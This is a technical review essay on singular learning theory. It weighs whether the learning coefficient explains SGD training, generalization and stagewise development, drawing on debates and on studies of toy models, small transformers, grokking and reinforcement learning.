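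But this line of work uses a different posterior from the one in SLT. Louis (2025) defines it in lecture slides with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit every training example and 0 for all others. For a classifier, a small change to the weights usually leaves every training label correct. The set of perfect solutions then has positive volume, V(ε) stops shrinking as ε falls, and λ is zero at almost every solution. A commenter on the April 2026 forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* raises this case and doubts that SLT offers any insight into it. So the experiments support a Bayesian view of training, but in a setting where the learning coefficient can't distinguish between most solutions.

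They also concern functions, while λ is defined on parameters. For example, a model with output θ₁θ₂x and a target of zero has a loss proportional to θ₁²θ₂², so every point on either axis computes the zero function. SLT implies that as n grows, the posterior gathers around the origin, where the axes cross. Counting how often SGD finds the zero function cannot show whether SGD gathers there too. One participant in the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory* could see why SGD would drift towards broad basins, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the crossings.

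The uneven noise in SGD weakens the Langevin argument because it changes where the process spends its time. Where the loss is flat, a random walk spends twice as long in a region with half the noise variance. λ is supposed to determine which solution is favored when losses are equal, but uneven noise could outweigh its effect. In the extreme case of a network that fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero and SGD stops moving.

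The author of *My impression of singular learning theory* also tried to get a number out of the argument. For SGD to imitate a Bayesian update on D tokens, 2B/ησ² should equal D. If σ² is about 1/N for a network with N parameters, this gives a learning rate of

η ≈ 2NB/D.

For a model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, the formula gives a learning rate of 100,000, whereas practical learning rates are well below 1. The author called this a bad prediction and concluded that the picture probably leaves out something important. At a learning rate of 0.1, an SGD run that reached its long-run distribution would act like a Bayesian learner with a million times as much data as the run actually used.

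But there is little reason to think that training reaches its long-run distribution. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), whose author disclaims deep knowledge of SLT, points out that large models are usually far from a minimum when training stops. The loss at that point seems to depend mostly on a noise floor set by the learning rate and the batch size. Parameter settings whose losses differ by less than the noise are effectively equivalent during optimization. The post calls regions of such settings "pseudo-singularities" and suggests that the arguments of SLT might apply to them. The result would be a theory of SGD at finite resolution, which nobody has worked out for realistic networks.

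A commenter under Skalse's post pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number) sometimes memorize the training examples even when a general solution is available. The commenter thought this could be explained only if SGD and Bayesian sampling are very different. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some posterior weight, so a Bayesian learner would sometimes find it too. Neither of them had figures on whether SGD finds it more often than the posterior implies, which is what matters for the comparison.

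Murfet told Skalse that he probably saw the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD as larger than Skalse did. A defender of SLT in the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* similarly says that SLT does not explain why networks trained by SGD generalize. The commenter expects posterior probabilities of regions to govern the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree", but says the work of showing this is still to be done. The evidence so far suggests a loose resemblance between the functions that SGD finds and those a Bayesian would favour, but it doesn't show that SGD tends to find parameters with a low λ.

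### The posterior as a measuring device

A weaker reading of the empirical work does not require SGD to resemble Bayesian sampling. An average over the localized posterior depends on the loss near the checkpoint and on the settings γ and β, not on how SGD reached that checkpoint.

The basic identities behind these measurements don't even need a singular model. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, starts from a posterior whose likelihood carries an exponent β. For any quantity f with a well-defined average,

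d/dβ (average of f) = covariance of f with the log-likelihood.

The proof takes two lines, writing the average as a ratio of two integrals and differentiating it with the quotient rule. Plummer notes that the proof does not depend on whether the model is regular or singular. A susceptibility is the same kind of derivative, taken with respect to a shift in the data distribution, and it also reduces to a covariance that one can estimate from samples.

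On this reading, an LLC estimate still describes how fast the loss rises when one perturbs the weights. If the sampler is sound and the settings stay fixed, a change in the estimate between two checkpoints reflects a change in the loss landscape around them. Researchers can correlate such changes with the appearance of a circuit and judge the correlation without relying on the theory's assumptions.

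A proponent who defends λ only as a measuring device must give up the theory's claims about training. The free energy formula no longer gives any reason to expect one solution rather than another, and λ/n no longer predicts the trained network's error. Timaeus's proposal that the landscape selects the algorithms a network ends up with also loses its basis, unless it has separate support. The proponent must also drop the prediction that λ rises when a learner moves to a lower loss as its data grow. Without that prediction, whether λ rises or falls in a transition is not evidence for or against the proponent's position.

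Proponents have reason to keep some of the stronger reading, because the argument for spending extra compute on λ was that it determines which solution is selected. If λ is just another measure of how well a network withstands disturbance, it competes with the Hessian and simple noise tests, which take less compute.

### Low coefficients and simple functions

Skalse's own objection concerns generalization, a network's ability to do well on examples outside its training set. He starts from a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. The network can fit the training images together with random labels on the test images, so it can express many functions that match the training data but fail on other images. Training nevertheless produces a function that generalizes, so it must have an inductive bias, a tendency to produce some of the fitting functions rather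 than others.

For a Bayesian learner, this preference comes from the prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions. Skalse argues that SLT ignores the details of both. Its theorems hold for almost any prior and a very wide class of maps, including those of models that generalize badly, so the theorems alone don't explain why neural networks generalize well.

The value of λ does depend on the map, so the objection isn't that SLT ignores the map altogether. One has to compute λ for the particular model and then show that the functions with low λ are the ones we would want. Skalse denies that the second step is automatic, and gives an example. Consider a model with 15 parameters that outputs the polynomial

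f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

and suppose that the only data point is (1, 1). The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower coefficient, because one can vary its five factors in many ways without changing their product, and that the model will therefore prefer complicated functions to simple ones.

Murfet doubted this particular calculation. He pointed out that many parameter settings encode the simple functions too, since setting one factor of a product to zero lets the others take any value. He was looking at an earlier version of the example with the data point (0, 0), which Skalse then changed. He said he couldn't tell without more thought which function had the lower coefficient.

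The rules for combining learning coefficients show that Murfet's doubt was justified. If the true function is x⁴ and the inputs vary enough to determine a polynomial of degree four, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient of the polynomial, and each error depends on its own group of parameters. Each group contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its product must equal 1 or 0. If the product must equal 0, each factor alone has a learning coefficient of 1/2, and the smallest one counts. So λ = 5/2 for x⁴, and by the same argument for x and every other polynomial in the model. The multiplicity m is 10 for x and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the simpler function through the log log n term. If the data distribution is instead the single point (1, 1), only the sum of the polynomial's five coefficients matters, and λ is 1/2 at every solution.

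The polynomial doesn't show what Skalse intended, but his general point doesn't depend on it. Lau and colleagues provide an example that works, using a parameter that moves a model between the identity function and a random table, where the table has the much lower coefficient. Murfet immediately conceded that such models exist.

Murfet replied that λ was never claimed to measure simplicity in Skalse's sense, which was something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the function, whereas λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a given model. One can build a model in which refinement is hard near a simple function and easy near a complicated one, and Murfet saw no contradiction in that.

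Murfet then split the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, when classical criteria penalize every parameter. He thinks SLT comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the asymptotic limit and SGD. For Skalse's digit classifier, a regular model with 500,000 parameters would have λ = 250,000. With 50,000 examples, the formula λ/n would then give an expected error of 5 nats per image (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of only 2.3 nats. If λ were 500, the formula would give 0.01 nats.

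The second half asks why neural networks, out of all such models, generalize on the data people care about. Murfet agreed that SLT doesn't answer this. The theory reduces the question to why networks have low coefficients on natural data, which he said he didn't know much about. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and he later added a note to his post pointing readers to the exchange.

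They agreed on a good deal by the end. Murfet accepted that some introductions to SLT had led readers to think the second question was solved. Skalse accepted that the reduction to λ is relevant and not trivial, called his polynomial example pathological, and said that low coefficients almost certainly go with simple functions in neural networks. Both expected SLT to be more useful for studying abrupt changes during training than for explaining generalization. They still differed on what to study. Skalse would study the map from parameters to functions directly, because experiments suggest that random parameters give simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones. A commenter on Skalse's post objected that this doesn't explain the simplicity bias either. I think that is right in the sense that it leaves open why the map has this property.

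In the same discussion, another participant sketched why a low λ might correspond to a simple function. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the model has four, one neuron is spare, its weights are partly free, and λ is low. If the generating network also had four, the weights would not have this freedom. Skalse answered that this assumes small networks describe the world well, which is close to what needs explaining.

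### Unlimited data and smooth losses

Skalse also thinks that SLT's infinite-data results don't address the puzzle of why networks generalize from few examples relative to their size. Classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved model generalizes when data is unlimited.

Defenders reply that asymptotic formulas often work long before the limit. Murfet regards their validity as an empirical question, and told Skalse that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at small n in a toy model. The defender in the April 2026 discussion adds that calling SLT a theory of infinite data is misleading, because much of its mathematics concerns the difference between finite-sample and population loss. An opponent there narrowed the dispute to whether n L_n and λ log n are larger than the terms the expansion neglects. He guessed that networks usually start to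 generalize before n is large enough for this to be true.

The neglected terms are a concern for large networks because they may grow with the number of parameters, even though they stay bounded as n grows. For the two solutions compared earlier, with coefficients of 10 and 50, the λ log n terms differ by 368 at 10,000 examples. If the network has a million parameters and the neglected terms differ by only 0.001 per parameter, their total difference is 1,000, which outweighs the 368.

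The theory also assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point. Watanabe's use of resolution of singularities depends on this. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network need not be analytic. The usual response is to replace ReLU with a smooth function that is almost identical. Skalse finds this acceptable by itself but not in combination with the infinite-data limit, and a small example supports his objection. The loss |w| has learning coefficient λ = 1, because the region |w| < ε has length 2ε. For every δ > 0, the analytic function √(w² + δ²) − δ stays within δ of |w|, but it behaves like w²/(2δ) near zero and so has λ = 1/2.

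The kinks can also change where the posterior concentrates. On the square from −1 to 1, the losses θ₁²θ₂² and min(|θ₁|, |θ₂|) are both zero exactly on the two axes. With min(|θ₁|, |θ₂|), about 10% of the region where the loss is below a small ε lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates, however small ε is. With θ₁²θ₂², the share is 42% at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². The low-loss volume does concentrate at the crossing in this analytic case, but slowly, because λ is 1/2 everywhere on the axes and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin. Skalse warned against expecting to understand a network from a few highly singular points, and for crossings of this kind the warning holds even when the loss is analytic.

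λ can still be meaningful for ReLU networks. The volume law can hold without analyticity, and Aoyagi has derived coefficients for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *My impression of singular learning theory* argues that whatever makes networks generalize can't depend on the behaviour of the loss at arbitrarily small scales, because computers store weights with limited precision and engineers have kept lowering that precision without ruining generalization.

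### Singularities that are only approximate

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has used LLC estimates in his own research, objects mainly to the scale of the singularities. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), he accepts the Bayesian picture for the sake of argument and agrees that, for any fixed network, the theorems give the right answer once n is large enough. But he argues that this n may be absurdly large, in the worst case exponential in some power of the number of parameters, and that the answer there may be uninteresting.

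When researchers describe what a network has learned, they describe an idealization, such as a smooth function that the network's neurons can only approximate. The idealized model's loss may have a singular minimum, but the true loss differs slightly, and almost any small change to a function turns a degenerate minimum into an ordinary one with positive curvature. In the limit of infinite data, the learning coefficient depends on the true loss, so it does not reflect the idealized model's degeneracy.

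Exact symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons, come from the architecture and so hold for any data, but Murfet, in his conversation with Filan, distinguished them from the degeneracy that differs between solutions. Some of this degeneracy is also robust. For example, a dead ReLU neuron whose input is well below the threshold on all the data stays dead after any small change to the weights or the data. This is because ReLU is constant below its threshold, while no analytic activation function is constant over a range of inputs.

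One parameter is enough to see what a small perturbation does. Let

K(w) = w⁴ + εw², with ε = 0.001.

Without the quadratic term, λ would be 1/4, but that term dominates near zero and raises λ to 1/2, the value for a regular model. The two terms are equal where w² = ε, and each is then ε², or one millionth. The quartic term dominates at losses above that. Since a posterior on n examples is concentrated where the loss is around 1/n, the change from 1/4 to 1/2 should come at about n = 1/ε², or a million examples.

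To follow the change, one can define an effective coefficient as n times the posterior average of K. This equals the slope of the free energy against log n, and under an exact volume law with m = 1 it equals λ. With a flat prior the values are:

| Examples n | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 |

*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) interprets such curves physically by treating sample size as an inverse temperature and defining a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity. A system with a small energy scale looks different above and below the corresponding temperature, and here ε² is that energy scale.

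The example supports Vaintrob's main point that a theorem about the limit n → ∞ can't justify using 1/4, since the true coefficient is 1/2 and the singularity is an idealization. A separate argument about scale justifies using 1/4 at 10,000 examples. But the example also supports the proponents' practice, because the actual value at 10,000 examples is 0.27, much closer to the singular idealization's 0.25 than to the exact limit of 0.5. A researcher who relied on the Hessian, which is positive at the minimum, would get 0.5 and be wrong by almost a factor of two. With ε = 0.0001, the shift from 1/4 to 1/2 would not come until about 100 million examples.

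The estimator extends this range because it samples at β = 1/log n, so its result depends on n/log n rather than n. At a million examples, n/log n is about 72,400, and the estimate is 0.29 instead of 0.37. The measured LLC therefore depends on the resolution of the measurement, which is also how the "pseudo-singularities" of *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* would affect it. If the noise in SGD hides losses below one in a million, the quadratic term makes little difference to training.

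### Many parameters at once

With a single parameter, 1/4 is nearly right over a long range of n. A network has many parameters, and their small terms can differ in size. For example, a model might have 1,000 independent directions of the form w⁴ + εw², with values of ε spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.1. Each direction's coefficient shifts from about 1/4 to about 1/2, at dataset sizes ranging from about 100 examples to 10 billion. The model's effective coefficient is about 310 at 10,000 examples, 375 at a million and 440 at 100 million. Because it rises steadily across the whole range, no single λ describes the model.

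Vaintrob argues that real weight matrices are like this. His test case is a network that must reproduce a fixed matrix M as a product of two trainable matrices. The Bayesian answer depends on the singular values of M, which measure how strongly M stretches its input in each of its principal directions. ("Singular" here has a different meaning from the one in singular learning theory.) SLT gives the right asymptotic formula if some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero value.

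Vaintrob reports that most of the singular values in trained networks roughly follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.5 and a first value of 1, the 100th value is 0.1000 and the 101st is 0.0995, so there is no gap below which the values can be treated as zero. He says that if one treats the small values as zero anyway, SLT gets even the power of n in the free energy wrong. He considers this the most damaging of his examples because people factorize the weight matrices of real networks. He omits most of the mathematics and concedes that this factorization may not be a good model of learning in general.

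His other example is modular addition with squared error, a standard task for studying grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it generalizes. A mean-field analysis of this task replaces the interactions among many neurons with their average effect. It implies that each neuron's input weights are drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and that the outputs are nearly correct because the neurons' errors average out. To first order, the free energy is then the number of neurons times a constant, which is an integral over that distribution. Vaintrob reports that experiments with Langevin sampling confirm the predictions. No neighbourhood of a singular point determines the result, and the constant is not a rational number, whereas a learning coefficient must be rational.

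The irrational constant matters little in practice, since no noisy estimate could detect it. The order of the limits matters more. SLT fixes the network and lets the data grow, whereas mean-field theory lets the number of neurons grow. According to Vaintrob, mean-field theory holds as long as the number of training samples, n, is below an exponential in the number of neurons. Lau and colleagues' small transformer had about two parameters for every three training sequences, so it doesn't seem small relative to its data.

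### Thermodynamic or singular

Vaintrob praises several of the experiments, including Timaeus's work on susceptibilities and his own with Nina Panickssery, in which LLC estimates followed the description length of the algorithms that networks had learned for modular addition. But he objects to explaining the results by singularities. The studies measure free energies, heat capacities and susceptibilities, which exist for any Bayesian system, and none of them checks that an expansion around a singularity describes the network. He would call the results thermodynamic and reserve "singular" for cases where somebody has shown that the singularity governs the behaviour.

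If the measurements are thermodynamic, their success supports applying statistical physics to neural networks, and it supports mean-field theory as much as SLT. Plummer's identity also suggests this, because it would hold even in a network with no singularities. Vaintrob's proposal also fits the measuring-device reading, which already excludes the claims that depend on the infinite-data limit.

A commenter defending the theory in the April 2026 discussion answered part of this. The commenter argued that asymptotic expansions are common in physics and that theory alone can't show when they apply, so experiments are needed. The opponent replied that one can also work out cases on paper, as Vaintrob tried to do with the factorized matrix. The defence does not address Vaintrob's claim that the singularities themselves are approximate.

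An experiment could test this by varying nβ. If a singularity governs a network's behaviour over some range of nβ, LLC estimates should stay level across that range, as they nearly do below 100,000 in the one-parameter example. If the small terms come in all sizes, the estimates should keep climbing. Vaintrob says that they don't level off in the cases of interest, but he gives no measurements. For a transformer, one would take a single checkpoint and repeat the estimate over several powers of ten in nβ, scaling the penalty γ in proportion so that it doesn't distort the comparison.

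## Does the learning coefficient mark real stages of training?

To calculate when a Bayesian learner should move to a solution with a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient (λ), researchers need the loss and λ of both solutions, which they rarely know for a neural network. An exception is the toy model of superposition, which Anthropic researchers published in 2022 to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

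### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a version with six inputs, two hidden dimensions and 18 parameters. Only one input is active at a time, and the network compresses it to a point in the plane and tries to reconstruct all six inputs from that point. Each input's weights form an arrow in the plane, so one can draw what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. At the hexagon, six arrows of equal length point to the corners. At the pentagon, only five do, and the network ignores the sixth input.

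Here one can find λ by counting. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions at the hexagon and gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the ignored input's arrow and bias can vary as well. That frees three more parameters, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The loss is 0.04819 at the hexagon and 0.06874 at the pentagon, and the posterior should therefore move from pentagon to hexagon when

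0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

The constant 2.75 is an estimate of the prior's effect, since the prior gives less weight to the hexagon's larger parameters. The solution is n = 601, but it would be about 445 without the constant, so the terms that the asymptotic theory neglects matter here.

Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each sample size, and found the change between 600 and 700 examples. They had not fitted any number in the calculation to these samples. This is a quantitative success for the theory, though only for a Bayesian learner with 18 parameters. They make no claims for fewer than 400 examples, where it becomes hard to tell which polygon a posterior sample belongs to.

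The SGD runs changed in the direction the theory predicts but did not end where it predicts. Each training run used 1,000 examples. Of 30 runs that started near a square, most made no transition. The rest moved between plateaus whose losses matched those of the known critical points. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior on 100 examples, showed the same plateaus. At every transition that Chen and colleagues list, the loss fell and the estimated λ rose.

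However, they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although at 1,000 examples the formula gives the hexagon about 1,700 times the pentagon's weight. Instead, SGD moved to a variant of the pentagon in which the ignored input's arrow has length zero and its bias is a fixed positive value. This variant has the same coefficient as the hexagon, 8.5, but a higher loss, 0.0618. By Chen and colleagues' values, a Bayesian learner would prefer it to the plain pentagon only after seeing about 1,600 examples. SGD reached it with 1,000 examples by going over them thousands of times. So even where the coefficients are known exactly, we can't convert the Bayesian learner's sample size into SGD's training time.

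Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves between two solutions, the posterior would make the same move at some sample size. They note that the converse can fail if a barrier in the loss separates the solutions. Because SGD's transitions lower the loss, the hypothesis mostly requires that λ rise. Their analysis supports it except for two transitions between very degenerate squares, where the evidence is inconclusive. For those two, the predicted sample sizes are small, and slight changes in λ or the constants could eliminate the predicted transition. The estimator also returned negative values at some of these squares until they adjusted its step size, so those estimates are useful mainly for their order.

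A rising λ is also weak evidence for SLT in particular. Deep linear networks learn one component of the data after another, and theorists had explained this from the dynamics of gradient descent without using the posterior. The toy model's stages are visible without the LLC, as plateaus in the loss curve.

### Stages in two small transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of a transformer. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used the LLC curve to define the stages. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and put a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time came close to zero. They interpret a plateau as a period when the network stays near one solution, as in the toy model, and describe this as an analogy with Bayesian learning. The theory does not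 predict how many stages there should be, when they should begin, or what the network should be learning in each.

Hoogland and colleagues studied two models. One is a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. The other has about 50,000 parameters and does in-context linear regression. Each of its sequences contains pairs (x, y) from a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model must predict y for a new x. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model has to infer it from those pairs. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to divide each model's training into five stages, then looked for matching changes in behaviour and structure.

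| Stage | Training steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Token positions start to matter; the model learns common three- and four-token phrases |
| Language 3 (LLC falls) | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model learns from context |
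| Language 5 | after 17,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | The model predicts about zero, the best guess that ignores the context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | The model learns from the examples in the context |
| Regression 3 and 4 (LLC falls) | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Predictions worsen for unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | None found |

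The induction circuit is the most convincing match, because researchers already knew how to recognize it. The boundaries are only approximate, though. The circuit's heads start to pass information to each other in the second language stage, before their attention patterns change much, and the previous-token score rises through both the third and fourth stages. The regression model's predictions come closest to zero slightly after its first stage ends. With so many measures, some would also probably change during almost any long stretch of training. A comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.

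Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions when they retrained the models from other random seeds, so the boundaries are unlikely to be just noise in one curve. They don't claim that other architectures or datasets would give the same stages, and they say a causal link between degeneracy and structure still has to be established.

The behavioural scores show most of the matched changes directly, without the LLC, and they also show what changed. But designing them requires knowing what to look for, while measuring the LLC does not. This is most valuable in the third and fourth regression stages, when the model was still improving on typical sequences while getting worse on large inputs, so its ordinary loss did not reveal the decline. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also tried statistics of the Hessian, which did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did.

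Estimating the LLC at all the language model's checkpoints took considerable compute, about 200 GPU hours. Using fewer sampling chains reduced this to about two TPU hours for each additional training run.

### When the coefficient falls

The stages with a falling LLC are a problem for the Bayesian account. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than an earlier one, its free energy is lower at every sample size, apart from the neglected terms. A Bayesian learner would then have preferred the later solution from the start instead of passing through the earlier one. Chen and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, where they say that no Bayesian transition exists if the loss, the LLC and the constant term all fall. In the third and fourth regression stages, the loss on typical sequences and the LLC fell together.

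Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that neither SLT nor the theory of deep linear networks explains this. They note that lowering λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they don't give a full explanation. One possibility is that SGD can only reach the simpler solution through the more complex one, a kind of path that SLT doesn't describe.

They conjecture that the vanishing normalization weights explain part of the fall. Each of these weights multiplies one dimension of the network's internal state. If a weight becomes exactly zero, the parameters that act only through that dimension no longer matter, and the true λ falls. If the weight shrinks from 1 to 0.01, λ stays the same, but the curvature in the directions of those parameters falls by a factor of 10,000. The estimate falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. By the formula given earlier, a direction with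 nβc = 100γ contributes 0.495 to the estimate before the weight shrinks and only 0.005 afterwards.

Something like this seems to happen in a much simpler model, which Lakkapragada (2025) studied in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. He fitted polynomials of degrees up to about 1,000 to data from a bounded interval. His LLC estimates were below the value for a regular model, and they were lower still for narrower intervals. This is probably because the high powers hardly affect the loss. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, x¹⁰ never exceeds 0.001, so at his penalty of γ = 1 its coefficient adds almost nothing to the estimate. Lakkapragada instead argues that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, but the model stays regular because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

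A falling LLC estimate is therefore good evidence that the network has become less sensitive to some of its weights. It is much harder to tell whether the network has also moved to a solution with a lower λ.

### A general solution that gives way

Sometimes a network learns a general method and later loses it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using transformers that learn in-context regression from a limited set of rules. When the set is neither very small nor very large, the transformers first behave like ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule and favours small coefficients. Later they specialize in the rules that occur in training. Carroll and colleagues showed this change by using principal component analysis to project the paths of the training runs onto a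 few shared directions.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training rules because it doesn't use the fact that only these rules occur. The specialized solution has a lower loss but must encode the rules, so it should have a higher λ. The transformer learns ridge regression first and moves to the specialized solution once the reduction in loss outweighs the increase in complexity. To test this explanation, they measured the LLC of their transformers, and they report that the measurements support it.

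The same trade-off suggests why the effect needs intermediate diversity. Ignoring the constant, the posterior switches to the specialized solution when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. With few rules, specializing lowers the loss a lot and raises λ only a little, so the general phase should be brief. With very many rules, specializing raises λ a lot and lowers the loss only a little, so training may end before the switch. This is a more demanding use of the theory than matching the bends of a curve, because it explains why a network should move away from the method that generalizes better. However, principal component analysis revealed the transition, and the theory was used to explain it afterwards rather than to predict it.

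The result also means we can't conclude from a rise or fall in the LLC alone that a network has become more specialized. Hoogland and colleagues describe their regression model as specializing to its training distribution too, but its LLC fell as it did so. That model saw a new rule in every sequence and specialized in typical input sizes, whereas Carroll and colleagues' transformers specialized in particular rules.

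### Grokking

A network that groks may have a training loss close to zero long before it generalizes. The memorizing and generalizing solutions then differ only in λ in the free energy formula, so the LLC should fall as the network moves from the first to the second. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* develops this idea for addition modulo a prime p, using a network with one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its input.

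The paper derives a coefficient for a generic generalizing solution of a network that is not too wide:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

In the experiments, the final LLC rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula requires. But the network has 3pK parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 3pK/2, which also rises linearly with both. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and the regular model would have 81,408. The only degeneracy in the formula is the freedom to rescale each neuron, and the linear fits cannot show whether the theory does better than counting parameters.

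The paper's formulas also don't show that memorizing has the higher coefficient. They put the memorizing solution's coefficient between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,100 at the same size, which is far below the value for generalizing. The range is this low because the calculation for memorizing holds the input weights fixed, which leaves out two thirds of the parameters. As the paper allows, a generalizing solution could have a lower coefficient than the generic formula gives if many of its neurons duplicated one another, but it would need fewer than about 344 distinct neurons out of 1,024 to get below 27,100.

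The case therefore rests on the measured curves, which the paper averages over 100 training runs at this size. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The theory leads us to expect the fall. The earlier rise is harder to explain from λ, unless the training loss was still falling enough to offset it.

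The paper also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. The trace peaked before generalization and then fell, staying close to the LLC until grokking was over, so researchers could have used the trace to detect the transition. The two diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise.

The paper attributes this late difference to the network becoming simpler in some directions and sharper in others. That is plausible, but ordinary curvature can produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 directions have curvature 1, and later 500 of them have curvature 3 while the other 500 are flat. The trace rises from 1,000 to 1,500 while λ falls from 500 to 250. Counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues would also reveal this fall. The experiment shows that the LLC contains information missing from the trace, but doesn't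 establish whether it contains any missing from the full set of eigenvalues.

A footnote in Lakkapragada's paper describes an unpublished trial on sine waves in which a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized. Lakkapragada gives no figures, but the result is a reason not to compare LLCs between different kinds of network. It fits the caution that λ measures the freedom within one parametrization.

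### How long a transition takes

SLT predicts which of two solutions Bayesian learning favors, but not how long SGD takes to get from one to the other. Lakkapragada proposed that the number of training steps between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy. He modelled this rule on the Arrhenius law of chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier.

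He trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 on 40% of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. When he plotted the logarithm of the waiting time against the change in free energy, the fitted line sloped downwards. He counts this as agreement with the hypothesis, though with a low R², so the free energy explained little of the variation. His printed formula, however, gives an upward slope for a positive effective temperature, so he must have reversed a sign in either the formula or the plot.

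Lakkapragada repeated the test with 60 toy models of superposition, where a single run can make several transitions. Here the line sloped upwards, but it had sloped downwards when he used a cruder way of detecting transitions that didn't smooth the loss. He rightly calls this experiment inconclusive.

SLT doesn't imply the rule, so neither result is evidence against SLT. The chemical law concerns the height of the barrier, and two reactions that release the same energy can run at very different speeds. Lakkapragada measured only the difference between the starting and end points, and names a method for estimating the barrier as future work. In the toy model, such a barrier may keep SGD at the pentagon.

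### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the rewards its actions bring. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free energy formula to this setting. They replace the loss with the regret G, the gap between the best possible expected return and the policy's expected return. Their posterior is proportional to exp(−nG_n(w)) times the prior, where n is the number of recorded episodes and G_n is the regret estimated from them. Earlier versions of the policy produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each one by how likely the current policy would have been to produce it.

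The main theorem requires that no possible episode has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting point. This holds, for instance, if actions have predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance. Elliott and colleagues also say that how this posterior relates to training by SGD is still an open question.

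They used the theory to predict that, in ordinary deep reinforcement learning, regret should fall in sudden steps between plateaus and the LLC should rise at each step. They tested this on a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. There were only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

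The typical run went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, taking the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the mean LLC was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. Both predictions held. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced two transitions most often. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the second phase.

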